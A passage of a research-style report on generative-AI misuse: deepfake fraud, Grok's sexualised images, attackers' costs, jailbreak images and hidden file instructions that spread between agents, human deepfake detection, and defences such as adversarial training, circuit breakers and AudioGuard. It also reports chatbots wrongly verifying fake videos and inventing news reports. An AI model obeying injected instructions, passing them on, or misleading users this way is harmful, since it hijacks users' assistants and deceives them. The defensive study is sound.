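Criminals also use cloned voices for fraud. In January 2026, Microsoft acted against RedVDS, a service that rented computers to fraudsters, who also used face-swapping, voice-cloning and video-manipulation tools. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* links the service to about $70 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025. Much of this fraud relied on fake emails and stolen accounts, so the total doesn't measure losses from fake voices or faces alone.

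### Sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025, the social network X gave users a photo-editing feature powered by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could undress real people in photographs they found online, and SpaceDaily reports that simple text prompts were enough. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent.

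Estimates of the scale differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It used a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images, so the estimate for children comes from only about 100 images.

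According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center used an AI tool to classify the images and didn't examine the prompts. Its total therefore includes both edited photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone. Some users may have disguised their requests, but the feature also followed plain ones, which is enough to explain the large number of images. Users didn't need to alter a photograph before uploading it.

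Adversarial inputs would have been more useful after X tightened its rules. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that such images were still on the platform in June. But an image can stay online long after someone makes it, so the report doesn't show that users were getting past the new restrictions, or how. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October.

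### Why attackers may not bother

Researchers have demonstrated more attacks than attackers are known to have used. AudioHijack and the experiments on commercial chatbots and video generators show that some attacks can work on real products, but they don't show that anyone outside research has a reason to use them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers prefer simple tactics. They wrote the paper after a July 2022 research seminar where some industry participants kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

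They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

This sample may have missed the best attacks, though, because the experts would not have seen any page that the detector rated harmless with high confidence. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody used complicated ones.

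Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a model is only one part of the system an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and the early ones block attacks that send many queries. An optimised input that could fool the deep-learning model in a later layer is useless if an earlier layer stops it.

The rest of their argument is that a rational attacker uses the method that takes the fewest resources, including the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 but was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Academic research usually judges attacks by the number of queries, which favors the winning team's attack, but a criminal with little time might prefer the third-placed team's.

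The researchers found that academic work largely ignores such costs. They identified 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider usually can't see such a system's gradients or send it test queries. The argument is less convincing for generative models, because anyone with an account can query a commercial chatbot, and an attacker can often download a related model to use as a surrogate.

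Attackers also don't have to compute gradients to make adversarial inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep those that work best. Writing a request into a picture takes even less skill. So even if real attackers don't compute gradients, as the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues claims, they may still be using adversarial images that need no optimisation.

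### What absence from the record can show

If $n$ attacks take place and each has an independent chance $r$ of reaching the public record, the chance that none of them appears there is

$$(1-r)^n .$$

A lack of public reports is good evidence against widespread use of adversarial inputs only if people usually recognise and report these attacks. If one attack in ten became public, the chance of seeing no reports after 29 attacks would be about 5%. If one in a hundred did, it would take about 300 attacks for the chance to fall that low.

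$r$ is probably low. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot with an altered image has no reason to report it, and there may be no victim yet to do so. If an altered photograph makes a model describe the wrong scene, the user may take this for an ordinary mistake. A user whose voice assistant sends an unexpected email might notice the email but not suspect that a song playing at the time caused it.

Investigators may not be able to identify the method from the finished content either. Pindrop, a voice-analysis company, concluded from the fake Biden recording that it was made with ElevenLabs' software, but such analysis wouldn't necessarily show whether someone had altered the sample used to clone the voice. Investigators would need the original input to tell, and often only the attacker or the service has it.

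Public records can also be late. The FBI's first warning about impersonated officials, in May 2025, said that the campaign had begun in April 2025. By December, the FBI had traced the activity back to at least 2023. That campaign contacted people directly and still went on for well over a year before a public warning, so an attack that its victims can't see could go unreported for much longer.

Incident databases often rely on press reports and can lose details about how an incident happened. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that classifies news stories. Its entry *FBI Warns of AI Voice Impersonation Scams Targeting U.S. Officials* (2025) draws on outlets such as TechRadar, so it can't include a method that the FBI never published. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes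 all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the underlying estimate didn't separate pictures of real people from invented ones.

Company records have similar limits. Microsoft labels four of the operations it has disrupted since 2023 as AI abuse and mentions no optimised images or recordings in its descriptions of them. But each description is only a paragraph long, and a company can list only the operations it has discovered.

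Attackers don't need adversarial inputs to do serious damage, since ordinary prompts and cloning have already caused harm on a large scale. The 2022 database search provides little evidence about current use because it came before vision-language and audio-language models were widely used.

### What each route costs

The easiest method is to use a service that grants the request. Making the Biden recording took $150 and a willing acquaintance, and Grok's users at first needed only a photograph and a sentence. Running an open model without filters requires suitable hardware and some technical skill. Storm-2139's method was harder and riskier, since its members had to steal keys, maintain software and risk prosecution. Its customers could avoid most of that work by buying access.

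Making an optimised image requires additional expertise. It can take little computing, as with encoder attacks, but someone has to choose a surrogate, adapt the method and check that the result works on the target. Some methods, such as Jailbreak Connectivity, also need feedback from the target beforehand.

Suppose that each try costs $c$, including the risk of losing the account. An ordinary prompt works with probability $p$, the same prompt with an adversarial input works with probability $q$, and developing the attack costs $K$. If tries are independent, an attacker who wants $N$ successful outputs saves money by developing the attack when

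$$K<Nc\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}\right).$$

If ordinary prompts work 80% of the time, an attacker needs 1.25 tries per output on average, so even a perfect adversarial input would save only a quarter of a try. If better safeguards cut that success rate to 1%, an adversarial input that works half the time would reduce the average from 100 tries to two. Attackers have had little use for adversarial inputs so far, but stronger safeguards could make them worthwhile.

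The Storm-2139 case supports part of this reasoning. The group's members invested in getting around a service's restrictions and spread the cost over many users. A group could sell an optimised image in the same way if it worked for many requests, although a model update might soon make it useless. But Storm-2139 put its effort into stolen keys and text prompts, so better safeguards don't necessarily push attackers towards optimised images. Some will instead move to a more permissive service or an open model if its output is good enough.

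A third party who wants to control someone else's assistant can't type a request into the victim's account, but could put written commands in a web page, an email or other material the assistant reads. Hiding a command in a recording is an alternative to those written commands and to ordinary phishing. It would be most useful against an assistant that listens to outside audio and can act without asking its user to confirm.

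## How does such content spread, and what does it do to belief?

A hidden command can do more damage if the assistant that receives it passes it on. AI agents, models that use tools and memory to carry out tasks, can pass on an altered image or text when they chat or share files. Fabricated footage and speech spread mostly from person to person, so their effect depends on what viewers and listeners believe.

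### How one image can infect a group of agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that chat and share images. Each agent had a vision-language model, a record of its last few chats and an album of its ten latest images. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album to suit its plan for the chat and sent it with a question. The other replied and stored the image in its own album.

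The researchers optimised one image so that a questioning agent would select it whatever the agent's plan, and so that both the questioning and answering agents would output a specified harmful sentence when they were shown it. The answering agent then had a copy of the image, which it could send to another agent in a later round.

The share of agents that carry the image is $c$. The infection rate β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. A carrier also has a chance α of showing symptoms, meaning that it produces the harmful sentence.

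With $N$ agents there are $N/2$ pairs, and in a share $c(1-c)$ of them the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't. Each round therefore adds $\beta c(1-c)N/2$ carriers on average, while $\gamma cN$ carriers recover. Dividing by $N$ gives the rate of change:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c .$$

While the image is rare, $1-c$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta/2-\gamma)c$. The infection therefore grows only if

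$$\beta>2\gamma .$$

Growth stops when new infections balance recoveries, at $c=1-2\gamma/\beta$. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier can pass the image on only when it asks the question, which happens in half the rounds.

Suppose that β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. Early on, a carrier has a 40% chance of infecting another agent in each round and a 10% chance of recovering, so the number of carriers grows by about 30% per round. A carrier keeps the image for ten rounds on average, so at this stage it infects an average of four other agents. The average number of agents each carrier infects is called the reproduction number, and an infection grows when it is above 1. The number of carriers eventually levels off at 75% of the agents.

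If one agent in a group of 1,000 starts with the image, Gu and colleagues' formula gives about 24 rounds to infect half the group. For one agent in a group of a million, it gives about 47. Early growth is exponential, so a group a thousand times larger needs only about 23 more rounds. If γ rose to 0.4, the infection would eventually die out.

The simulations followed this pattern closely. With 256 agents, varied conversations and ε = 8/255, 82% of agents produced the exact harmful sentence in round 16 and 98% in round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round would have reached only an eighth of them in 32 rounds. Recovery also affected the spread. In another test, shrinking the album from ten images to two cut the share of agents producing the sentence in round 16 from 85% to 44%.

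In the largest run, nearly all of the million agents had produced the sentence before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums. Starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds, even if every carrier always passed the image on and never recovered.

Smaller changes to the image sometimes failed because the agents stopped producing the exact sentence (a drop in α), even though the image still spread from album to album (no drop in β).

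The simulation also made infection easy. Every agent took part in every round, met partners at random and always exchanged an image. The attacker knew the parameters of the agents' models and of the encoder that chose the images. Most runs used copies of one small model, LLaVA-1.5, but an image optimised on two models also infected a mixed group.

### Tests in more realistic agent systems

Two later studies, *Cowpox* (2025) and *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026), used the same simulated system to test defences against infectious images. Ma and colleagues' defence cut the share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%, but neither study shows how fast an image would spread among real assistants.

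Other researchers have tested altered images on more realistic software without measuring whether the images spread. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed image patches on web pages they controlled and showed them to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The patches had their intended effect on the computer in 20.3% of 600 cases. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, point out that a patch in a social media post could spread like a computer worm if it made an agent share the post.

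The test closest to everyday use involves text. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates 36 workplaces and social settings in which each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants can affect one another only through files their users share. The researchers hid an instruction in one file and counted an assistant as infected if its memory kept the attacker's goal. The table gives the average share of assistants infected and the share of runs in which the attack passed through a chain of at least four assistants.

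| Model | Assistants infected (%) | Chains of four or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 76 |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others each, on average. The number of infected assistants still grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Assistants adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time when they read an infected file, but most of the files they read were clean. Just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody. Unlike file sharing, the random pairing in *Agent Smith* gives each carrier a new partner every round.

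The attack also cost more to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find a version that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, and they stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost.

Such content would probably spread even more slowly outside the laboratory. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-copying messages, gives two reasons: real channels carry many other messages that compete with the attack, and some owners restrict what their agents may do.

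A single handover can make harm much more likely, though. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harmful task that another model had half finished. The agents did harm in 40% to 95% of these cases, compared with 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues stress that this doesn't demonstrate a cascade, because they didn't test whether the agents would pass the task on.

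Early signs of such text have also appeared outside research simulations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report that 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its own models against attacks, though they had no effect outside simulated tools. Altered images might spread by the same routes, but these studies didn't test that.

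### Can people recognise synthetic faces, video and voices?

On average, people are only slightly better than chance (50%) at spotting fabricated content. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. The preprint, *As good as chance*, covers 86,155 participants.

| Material | Accuracy (%) | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1 | 38.2 to 83.2 |
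| Video | 57.3 | 47.8 to 66.6 |
| Images | 53.2 | 42.1 to 64.6 |
| Text | 52.0 | 37.4 to 65.9 |
| All | 55.5 | 48.9 to 62.1 |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) conclude from 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, that people do better than chance. But the average accuracy they found was 56.1%, almost the same as the overall figure from Diel and colleagues. The reviews differ on whether this small advantage over guessing is statistically reliable, but either way it is too small to protect people.

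Training and other aids help somewhat. Diel and colleagues pooled experiments on feedback, AI support and similar methods, and found that accuracy rose to 65.1%. In the face experiments that tried to improve accuracy, it rose to 62.2%.

Averages like these depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose. *Is this real?* lists earlier video studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%. Fakes from newer generators are harder to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips, made with seven recent generators, of a person speaking in public. Viewers identified 52.6% of the generated clips, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two other recent collections of deepfakes.

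The study's subtitle, which says we can't tell fake from real anymore, overstates its results. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones, which would be about 64% accuracy with equal numbers of each. They could therefore tell the clips apart to some extent, but they still accepted nearly half of the fakes.

People's accuracy in telling real content from AI-generated content also depends on the subject. When Runway tested its own Gen-4.5 generator, accuracy was 57.1% overall, 58% to 65% for clips of people, and 45% to 47% for clips of animals and buildings. Runway sells the generator, so it has an interest in showing that its videos look real. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), a small study with 87 participants, found 60% accuracy and reported that viewers often mistook nature scenes for AI.

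An eye-tracking study with 40 participants, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), found no difference in gaze patterns between real and generated clips.

The voice research here tests whether listeners notice that speech is synthetic, not whether they recognise the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that clones sound realistic, but not more real than human voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people judge 40 faces and 40 voices. Participants did better than chance on both, but there was no evidence that people who were good at one were also good at the other. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for faces, but not for voices.

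Synthetic speech can also make a fake video more convincing. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) describe five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found deepfakes harder to spot when software supplied the voice than when a voice actor did.

Participants in recognition tests usually know that some of the material is fake, while people scrolling through a feed may not be looking for fakes. But people scrolling can often see who posted a clip and check whether anyone else reported the event, which participants can't do with a five-second test clip.

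### Does fabricated footage persuade more than text?

A realistic fake may be no more persuasive than a written lie. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes two survey experiments from autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. In the first, participants scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about Democratic primary candidates. The feed also contained either an ordinary attack ad or a made-up scandal, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a comic impersonation. The video was no more deceptive than the other forms of fake news. People mostly doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence.

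That comparison is the most direct evidence here, but it predates current generators, so it can't rule out that a better video would persuade more people than text does today.

A fake can also damage someone without deceiving the viewer. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which deepfakes made politicians seem to voice extreme or contradictory views. Supporters rated the politicians lower, even when they realised the videos were fake. Opponents' ratings hardly changed, because they were already very low. The videos didn't change broader political beliefs. American participants who saw a fake Nancy Pelosi video, for example, did not start supporting the Capitol riot.

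Emotion may explain some of this damage. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined the results of 24 experiments involving 20,685 participants in ten countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. Their effects on credibility and willingness to share depended on participants' media literacy.

### Calling a true recording fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by calling a real recording fake. People only need to know that convincing fakes exist for this to work, so nobody has to make one.

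*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested how politicians' replies to real scandals affect their support, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal and then read a reply that the researchers had written for the politician. Some replies stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others aimed to rally supporters against the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support more than silence or an apology when the scandal came from a written report, but they were largely ineffective against video.

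Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling genuine material fake can work for video too. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. On the second scale, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant that the video was technically manipulated.

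| Rating | Politician A, deepfake claim | Politician A, apology | Politician B, deepfake claim | Politician B, apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The difference in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, which is large for a single short statement (partial η² = 0.22). But a politician who apologizes admits the incident, so part of the difference may come from the admission lowering the ratings. Every group in the experiment read a reply. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues included a group that read no reply, but they didn't test an apology. Both results could therefore be right, because calling a video fake may be better for a politician than confessing but no better than saying nothing.

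Grohmann and colleagues offer another explanation. Participants in the earlier study rated half of the videos as somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe information they have come across before. Participants in their own study were less likely to know the politicians.

Belief in the lie accounted for only about a sixth of its effect on leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Participants may also have valued a firm denial or disliked the apology. Those who read politician A's apology were still undecided, on average, about whether the video was real. Their doubt can't have come from a deepfake claim, because they hadn't read one.

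### Distrust, sharing and reach

Doubting one video doesn't necessarily make people distrust the media in general. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that false claims of fakery lowered general trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought the real video was fake tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand.

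Watching fakes may have more effect than reading an accusation. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), 100 participants first watched either AI-generated or human-made videos, and then both groups watched human-made videos. Seeing realistic AI videos first disrupted confidence in the authentic ones. Training can have a similar effect. Ivory and colleagues cite research in which some training made people more sceptical of faces without making them more accurate.

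There is less evidence about behaviour. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who overestimated their ability to spot AI video also differed in their intention to share it. The test used 42 clips about health, the environment and entertainment, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. This association doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, and people who say they would share a clip may never do so. None of the persuasion experiments described here tracked whether participants later voted differently.

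These experiments also can't show how far a fake would spread on a platform, because the researchers chose who saw it. Reach can matter as much as persuasiveness. A clip that deceives 10% of a million viewers misleads as many people as one that deceives half of 200,000. Counts of a generator's output, such as the millions of images that Grok posted, don't show how many people saw each image. Records of the fake Biden robocall show how many calls were made, but not how many listeners believed it or stayed at home.

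There is a little evidence that repeated viewing can add to the harm. In the experiment that PsyPost describes, a second viewing further lowered American participants' opinions of the politician. However, two viewings in an experiment are a poor test of the effect of seeing a clip in a feed for weeks.

### When people ask an AI assistant

Chatbots can mislead people who ask them whether a video is real. NewsGuard tested three chatbots with videos from OpenAI's Sora. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, Grok failed to identify 95% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, failed on 92%, and the third chatbot failed on 78%. The Decoder also reports that the chatbots confidently repeated false claims and sometimes invented news reports as evidence for events that never happened.

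ChatGPT was probably running GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current rates may differ. The figures also cover only fake videos, so a chatbot that called every video fake would score perfectly even though it couldn't identify real ones.

Chatbots were cautious about written conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's research, but the Sora results suggest that this caution doesn't reliably extend to false claims in video. People may also find a fake clip more convincing when a chatbot wrongly verifies it, because the chatbot seems to be a second source. NewsGuard tested only the chatbots, not their users, so its results don't show whether this happens.

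### What adversarial inputs might change

None of these studies of people reports using footage or speech produced through an adversarial input. Their material came from cameras, voice actors, ordinary cloning software and ordinary prompts to video generators. Any conclusion about how adversarial inputs affect belief is therefore an inference from other synthetic media.

A video from a jailbroken generator is probably about as convincing as a similar video from a plain prompt, because viewers see the clip and not the request that produced it.

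In experiments by Li and colleagues, speech generated from an altered recording matched the target voice less closely than an ordinary clone did, so it may convince fewer listeners.

These experiments are harder to apply to semantic substitution, because the false content is in the assistant's description, not the picture. Whether people believe the description depends on how much they trust the assistant over their own eyes, which recognition tests don't measure. Blind users who rely on an assistant to describe pictures would be especially vulnerable, because they can't check the description against the picture.

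## Which defences work inside the AI system?

Developers can defend an AI system at several stages of processing. Software can clean the image or recording, training can make the encoder less sensitive to perturbations, and further training can disrupt harmful answers inside the language model. A separate guard model can screen inputs and outputs. All of these defences make known attacks less successful. Adversarial training has worked best against attackers who know about the defence, but it mainly protects against small perturbations.

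### Cleaning the input

Simple preprocessing of an input takes little compute, but *CoDefend* (2025) notes that it is often less effective against attackers who adapt to it. Diffusion purification adds random noise to an input and then removes it. Li and colleagues tested it on voices, but it can also clean pictures. It can also damage the original. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares several versions, including DiffPure, which works on the pixels, and CLIPure, which works on CLIP's features.

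Adding noise can help even if nothing removes it afterwards. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added random noise to attacked pictures before giving them to LLaVA. Its performance on them rose from near zero to about the level of models trained to resist attacks, and its performance on ordinary pictures barely changed. Noise disrupts the precise pattern an attack depends on but leaves the features of ordinary pictures roughly the same. It raised the similarity between the features of attacked pictures and their originals from 0.53 to 0.71.

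An attacker who expects the noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random samples of it. If η is the noise and $y$ the correct answer, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(F(x+\delta+\eta),\,y)\big].$$

The noise still helped considerably against this attack. But Malik and colleagues found that it didn't protect against fully white-box attackers who adapt to the defence, so they recommend noise only as a black-box defence.

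### Training the encoder on attacks

Adversarial training shows a model altered inputs and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage. The outer minimum adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that damage. Training alternates between the two, so the model always trains against attacks on its current weaknesses. In practice, a few steps of projected gradient descent approximate the maximum, because finding the true one would take too much computation.

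Many developers train only the image encoder this way and then put it into an existing vision-language model. FARE, a widely used method, keeps the new encoder's features close to those of the original CLIP so that the language model can still use them. Malik and colleagues compared FARE with encoders trained from the start on altered pictures and captions at very large scale. The table gives average scores for LLaVA with different encoders. The captioning score measures how closely captions match human-written ones, and it can exceed 100. The attacks were meant to ruin the answers at ε = 8/255, and the stronger one included further attempts on pictures where earlier ones had failed.

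| Training | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, no attack (%) | Questions, stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Same encoder, adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

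FARE lost two-thirds of its score when the attack became stronger, so the weaker test had greatly overstated its safety. The best model in the table did far better but still lost more than half of its captioning score. Adversarially training the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it lowered the normal captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero.

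The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures can be much larger in classification. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), CLIP correctly classified 59.7% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1.2% of attacked ones. TeCoA, another method of adversarial training, scored 34.9% on ordinary pictures and 18.9% on attacked ones, and FARE scored 48.8% and 14.0%. Robustness to small perturbations also doesn't necessarily help with difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), robust versions of CLIP did worse on such images than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

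In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this trade-off by moving parts of FARE, a robust encoder, into ordinary CLIP. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 0% to 55.0% when they replaced only CLIP's first layer with FARE's, and to 80.7%, close to the maximum, when they also added FARE's first attention block. FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, where much of the perturbation lies, and the attention block responds in almost the same way to any picture. Replacing deeper layers did little for robustness and made the encoder worse on kinds of pictures that weren't in FARE's training data.

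These results suggest that developers could protect only the early layers. In tests on 16 image datasets, a method that did this beat FARE by 10.8 percentage points on ordinary images and 4.4 points on attacked ones.

Adversarial training also covers only a limited range of attacks. The encoders that Malik and colleagues tested had been trained on pixel changes of up to about 4/255, while O-Attack had its highest success rates on commercial models at 16/255. Adversarial training is also not meant to stop requests written into a picture as readable text.

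### Disrupting harmful answers

Some defences ignore the input and try to stop the model from composing a harmful answer, whatever caused it. In circuit breaking, developers collect examples of harmful answers and retrain the model so that its hidden states no longer represent those answers in a usable way. If $h_0$ is a hidden state in the original model and $h$ the matching state in the retrained one, the two parts of the loss are roughly

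$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h,h_0)\big),\qquad L_{\text{harmless}}=\|h-h_0\|_2 .$$

The first part turns the states for harmful answers at right angles to the original ones, so the later layers can't use them to continue the answer. The second keeps the states for harmless answers unchanged. Training doesn't require examples of every attack, because an altered image and a clever sentence that produce the same harmful answer should lead to similar states.

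Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applied circuit breakers to LLaVA-NeXT and attacked it with optimised images at ε = 32/255. Across 133 harmful requests, with answers labelled by hand, the defence cut the compliance rate by 84%. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within 0.5% of the original model's. Instructing the model to avoid harmful answers gave almost no protection and lowered one of those scores by 3.3%.

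The protection can also carry over from text to images. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) tested Chameleon, a model that turns pictures and words into the same kind of token. Circuit breakers trained on text reduced the success rate of one image attack from 51.3% to 1.3%, no higher than the rate with no attack. But according to the paper, a more flexible way of optimising the image can help an attacker get around circuit breakers.

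As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, circuit breakers can't stop semantic substitution, for the same reason that output filters can't.

#### How the reported robustness fell

Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on two text models against an attacker who could directly change the numbers that represent the input words. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to Mistral and 9.6% of those to Llama 3. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised both figures to 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

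They improved the optimisation method and its starting point, which raised the attack's success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. They then generated 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted it as a success if any of them was harmful. The rest of the increase came from these extra tries, but the better optimisation alone showed that the original test was too weak.

Schwinn and Geisler say that this kind of access is unrealistic for closed commercial models. It is more relevant to open models, where an attacker can change any internal number. It is also a warning for image defences, because a language model receives pictures as similar lists of numbers. However, an attacker who can change only the pixels has less control over those numbers. Schwinn and Geisler didn't repeat the image test, so their work doesn't challenge the 84% reduction that Zou and colleagues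 found on LLaVA-NeXT with the attack they used.

### Guard models

Developers can add a guard model without retraining anything else. Most guards read text, however, and a transcript omits much of what can make a recording harmful. For example, a transcript of a false announcement may not show that the voice sounds like a president's.

AudioGuard, which Kang, Fang and Li (2026) released in April, therefore examines the sound and the words separately. One part scores the recording for signs such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice or gunfire. The other transcribes the speech and scores the words for risks such as fraud or misinformation. A set of rules then combines the scores. If $s$ is the score for a public figure's voice and $c$ the score for misinformation, one rule might be to block the recording when

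$$s\ge\tau_s\quad\text{and}\quad c\ge\tau_c .$$

A service can change the thresholds τ without retraining the guard. For example, it could allow a public figure's voice in a podcast but block it in a voice-cloning request.

Kang and colleagues also made AudioSafetyBench, a set of more than 10,000 recordings in 17 languages. They based its categories on the rules of more than 20 audio platforms and included harmless recordings that might cause false alarms, such as film sirens. A verdict on speech counted as correct only if the guard got both the sound and the words right. The table compares AudioGuard's accuracy with that of two large commercial models that the researchers prompted to act as judges.

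| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 83.2 | 35.7 | 28.9 |
| AudioSafetyBench, other sounds | 87.6 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs recordings | 89.0 | 73.2 | 40.0 |
| Average of four outside benchmarks | 87.6 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| Average of all seven tests | 87.1 | 74.0 | 67.2 |

AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by an average of 25 percentage points on its own benchmark, but by only 4 on outside benchmarks. The researchers designed the guard and the benchmark around the same list of risks, which gives AudioGuard an advantage. They also left out harmful recordings that ordinary transcript filters could catch. Still, the speech results show a real weakness in the commercial models, which often recognised harmful words but not whose voice was speaking them.

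AudioGuard scored 95.3% on a benchmark that includes optimised audio, but none of that audio was optimised to fool AudioGuard itself. An attacker who knew about AudioGuard could try to alter the transcript and the voice score at the same time.

OpenAI's approved-voice check for GPT-4o also screens sound, but it looks only for departures from a preset voice.

#### Attacking the judge

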